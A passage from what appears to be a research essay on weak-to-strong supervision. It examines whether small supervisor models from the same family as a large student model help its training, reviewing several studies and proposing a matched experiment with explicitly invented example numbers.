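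For language models, the nearest thing to a full comparison comes from Wu and colleagues, who gave each of two large models advice derived from small models in both families. No training of the large models was involved. GPT-4o-mini wrote critiques of the small models' wrong solutions to maths problems, and the method put a few relevant critiques in the large model's prompt. The scores are averages over three maths benchmarks:

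| Large model | Five solved examples | Critiques from the other family | Critiques from its own family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.8% | 70.3% | 71.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.3% | 64.9% | 66.2% |

Critiques from the other family provided a little over half of the benefit. Each large model gained another 1.3 points when the critiques came from its own family. Testing every combination rules out the explanation that the Qwen critiques were simply better, because the Llama model did better with the Llama critiques.

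The effect is small, though, and Wu and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary. One of the three benchmarks, AMC23, has so few questions that the 95% confidence interval for a score is nearly five points either way. Part of the benefit also had little to do with a model's particular mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B still averaged 69.7% on these benchmarks when they scrambled the labels that match critiques to kinds of failure.

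The result also does not imply that related supervisors are better for training, because similarity could help with critiques but hurt with labels. A critique that points out a possible mistake is useful only if the large model might otherwise make it. Related models tend to fail in similar ways, so their critiques are more relevant. But when a weak label contains a mistake the large model is also prone to, training on that label would reinforce the error.

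### When people supply the labels

Few studies compare a student trained on human labels with the same student trained on a weak model's labels. Tao and Li (2024) made this comparison in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, using about 100,000 pairs of chatbot answers labeled with crowd workers' preferences. They fine-tuned OPT-125M, a very small model, on some of these pairs and had it choose the better answer in the rest. They then trained two copies of each student on the remaining pairs, one with OPT-125M's choices and one with the crowd workers' choices. A separate reward model scored the students' answers.

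OPT students from 1.3B to 13B did about as well with the small model's labels as with human labels, and sometimes better. Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which are unrelated to OPT, all scored higher with the small model's labels than with human labels. The supervisor's size made little difference to a 1.3B student, which scored nearly the same with labels from OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B or Llama-3-8B.

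When GPT-4 compared answers from the two kinds of student on 100 prompts, each kind won about half the time. With so few prompts, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so this result can't rule out a moderate difference.

OPT-125M had learned its preferences from the same group of people, so it was closer to an imitation of them than to an independent supervisor. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a small model is a good substitute for a person. OPT-125M may have averaged out some of the people's careless choices, which would explain why its labels sometimes worked better than theirs. The human raters were probably better judges than a 1.3B model, so the human half of the experiment didn't test weak supervision.

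If human labels set the ceiling, Tao and Li's students recovered nearly all of the gap, whereas students in Burns and colleagues' reward-modelling experiments with the GPT-4 family usually recovered only about 10%. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Burns and colleagues measured how often a student predicted which answer people would prefer, while Tao and Li measured how highly another model rated the student's own writing. A student could do poorly on the first measure and well on the second, so the share recovered depends on the measure as well as on the supervisor.

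Tao and Li also looked at pairs where the small model and the human raters disagreed. The small model had picked the better answer nearly half the time, which they take as a sign that human labels are unreliable. But most of these disagreements may have been close calls, since they found that the small model was uncertain when two answers were similar in quality. If so, each side would be right about half the time by chance, and the result would be little evidence of whether people and small models make the same mistakes when one answer is clearly better.

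Replacing human judges with models seems to change the outcome of debate. Carro and colleagues report in their paper's title that people corrected their judgments through debate but weaker models did not. Model judges could therefore make debate look less useful than it would be with people.

An experiment with chess puzzles also gives indirect evidence about what human labels could achieve. People can often label easy cases correctly but can't label hard ones at all. Burns and colleagues imitated this using puzzles whose difficulty ratings come from how human players fare on them. They trained models on correct answers to puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1,300, then tested them on puzzles of every difficulty. Average accuracy improved, and the gains extended to puzzles harder than those in training, often to ratings of 1,500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2,000 or above, however,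 the models did about the same as they had without fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

The chess result is discouraging because even correct labels on easy puzzles didn't help with hard ones, so flawed human labels would probably do no better on that task. But on language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often performed well.

The questions that small models find hard may also differ from those that people find hard. Burns and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the difficulty of questions and compared its ratings with human ratings, where available, and with the confidence of weak models. The measures agreed fairly well on maths but poorly on some language tasks. For example, GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as harder, although the extra context may make them easier for a small model. Two supervisors with the same accuracy will mislabel different questions if one struggles with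 short questions and the other with long ones.

Burns and colleagues proposed a direct test in which third graders (aged eight or nine) supervise today's strongest models. If small models are a fair substitute for human supervisors, the results should be qualitatively similar to those with small models as supervisors. It is unclear whether anyone has run this test.

Such a test could be small. Forty children answering 100 simple science questions each would produce 4,000 labels. Researchers could then fine-tune a small model to match the children's accuracy, have it label the same questions, and train a copy of the same strong model on each set of labels. Apart from ordinary noise between training runs, any difference between the two copies would have to come from the kind of mistakes in the labels. The main weakness is that pretraining leakage would remain, because the strong model has read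 plenty of text by adults who know the answers.

### A test that separates likeness from ability

A family effect is hard to see in any single pair, because a relative can be a good supervisor for reasons that have nothing to do with being a relative. The remedy is the matched experiment, in which two equally accurate supervisors, one Qwen and one Llama, each teach a Qwen student and a Llama student. Some additions would make it more informative:

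- Check how the developer made the small models. A small model cut down from the large one should count as a separate condition.

- Before any weak-to-strong training, measure how often each supervisor and each student make mistakes on the same questions.

- Repeat the experiment with other random seeds, tasks and model sizes.

The family effect is the average score of the two related pairs minus the average score of the two unrelated pairs. The table shows three patterns such an experiment could produce. All the numbers are invented, and both supervisors are assumed to be 70% accurate.

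| Invented pattern | Qwen teaches Qwen | Llama teaches Llama | Qwen teaches Llama | Llama teaches Qwen | Family effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family makes no difference | 80% | 75% | 77% | 78% | 0 points |
| Relatives teach better | 80% | 77% | 75% | 76% | +3 points |
| Relatives teach worse | 77% | 74% | 78% | 79% | −3 points |

A related pair can have the highest score even when family makes no difference. In that row, the Qwen student scores three points higher than the Llama student with either supervisor, and either student scores two points higher with the Qwen supervisor's labels. Someone who looked only at the Qwen student might credit its two-point gain from the Qwen supervisor to their shared family. But the Llama student gains the same two points, so the advantage comes from the supervisor. This comparison should use accuracy instead of PGR, because the students have different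 ceilings and PGR would give more weight to the student with the narrower gap.

Detecting effects of this size takes a fairly large test. With 2,000 questions and scores near 78%, the standard error of the family effect is about 0.9 points if the four scores vary independently. An effect of three points would be clearly detectable, but detecting one as small as the 1.3 points that Wu and colleagues found with critiques would take about 4,000 questions. Differences between training runs would add noise.

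Goel and colleagues have trained such a grid with three families, but they did not match the supervisors on accuracy. If they released each pair's final accuracy on each task, anyone could make a first estimate of the family effect without training any models.

If supervisors from the student's own family teach worse than unrelated ones, measuring how many mistakes each supervisor and student share can help explain why. Shared mistakes are the likely cause if unrelated pairs with just as many of them do equally badly. In that case, choosing a supervisor from another family would help only if it reduced the overlap in mistakes. If related pairs still do worse at the same level of overlap, something else must be the cause, such as inherited weights. Distinguishing these explanations takes more than four models, because overlap has to vary both within families and between them.

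Several supervisors per family are necessary for another reason. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that equally accurate supervisors can differ greatly in how much they help a given student. They study students that learn a linear function under squared error, as in the simplest probes. In the basic version of their result,

student's error = A + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

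where A is the error the student would make even with correct labels. The student filters out the rest of the supervisor's error. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. This would happen if A were 2 and the student inherited 1 unit of error in one case and 4 in the other.

If a single Llama supervisor teaches a Qwen student badly, the reason may be that particular model's mistakes rather than its family. In Li and Cai's simulation, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34 when the mistakes were structured and 0.70 when they pointed in no particular direction. The size of this difference may not carry over to real language models, because Li and Cai ran no experiments on them and fine-tuning a whole network breaks the simulation's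 assumption of linearity. The kind of mistake also mattered in the artificial-label experiments in the GPT-4 family, where label sets with the same number of mistakes led to very different students.

Li and Cai also show that researchers can't tell from unlabelled data which supervisor is better. They construct two situations with identical inputs, supervisors' labels and resulting students, but different correct answers, so that the student does worse than its supervisor in one and better in the other. Researchers need some correct answers to tell which situation they are in. They may not need many, because the number required to choose among supervisors depends on how many ways the resulting students differ, which is at most one fewer than the number of supervisors. Because its results varied across datasets, EleutherAI similarly concludes that even when a student generalizes well, someone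 has to verify this with a signal more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

The same grid can include human supervisors. They would label the same examples as the two small models, on a task where they are also about 70% accurate, and each large model would train on their labels. People aren't related to any of the students, so the fair comparison is with the unrelated pairs, which average 75.5% in the invented pattern where relatives teach better. If students trained on human labels also averaged about 75%, an unrelated small model would be a reasonable substitute for a person on that task. If those students averaged 71%, experiments with related or unrelated small models as supervisors would overstate what people could achieve.
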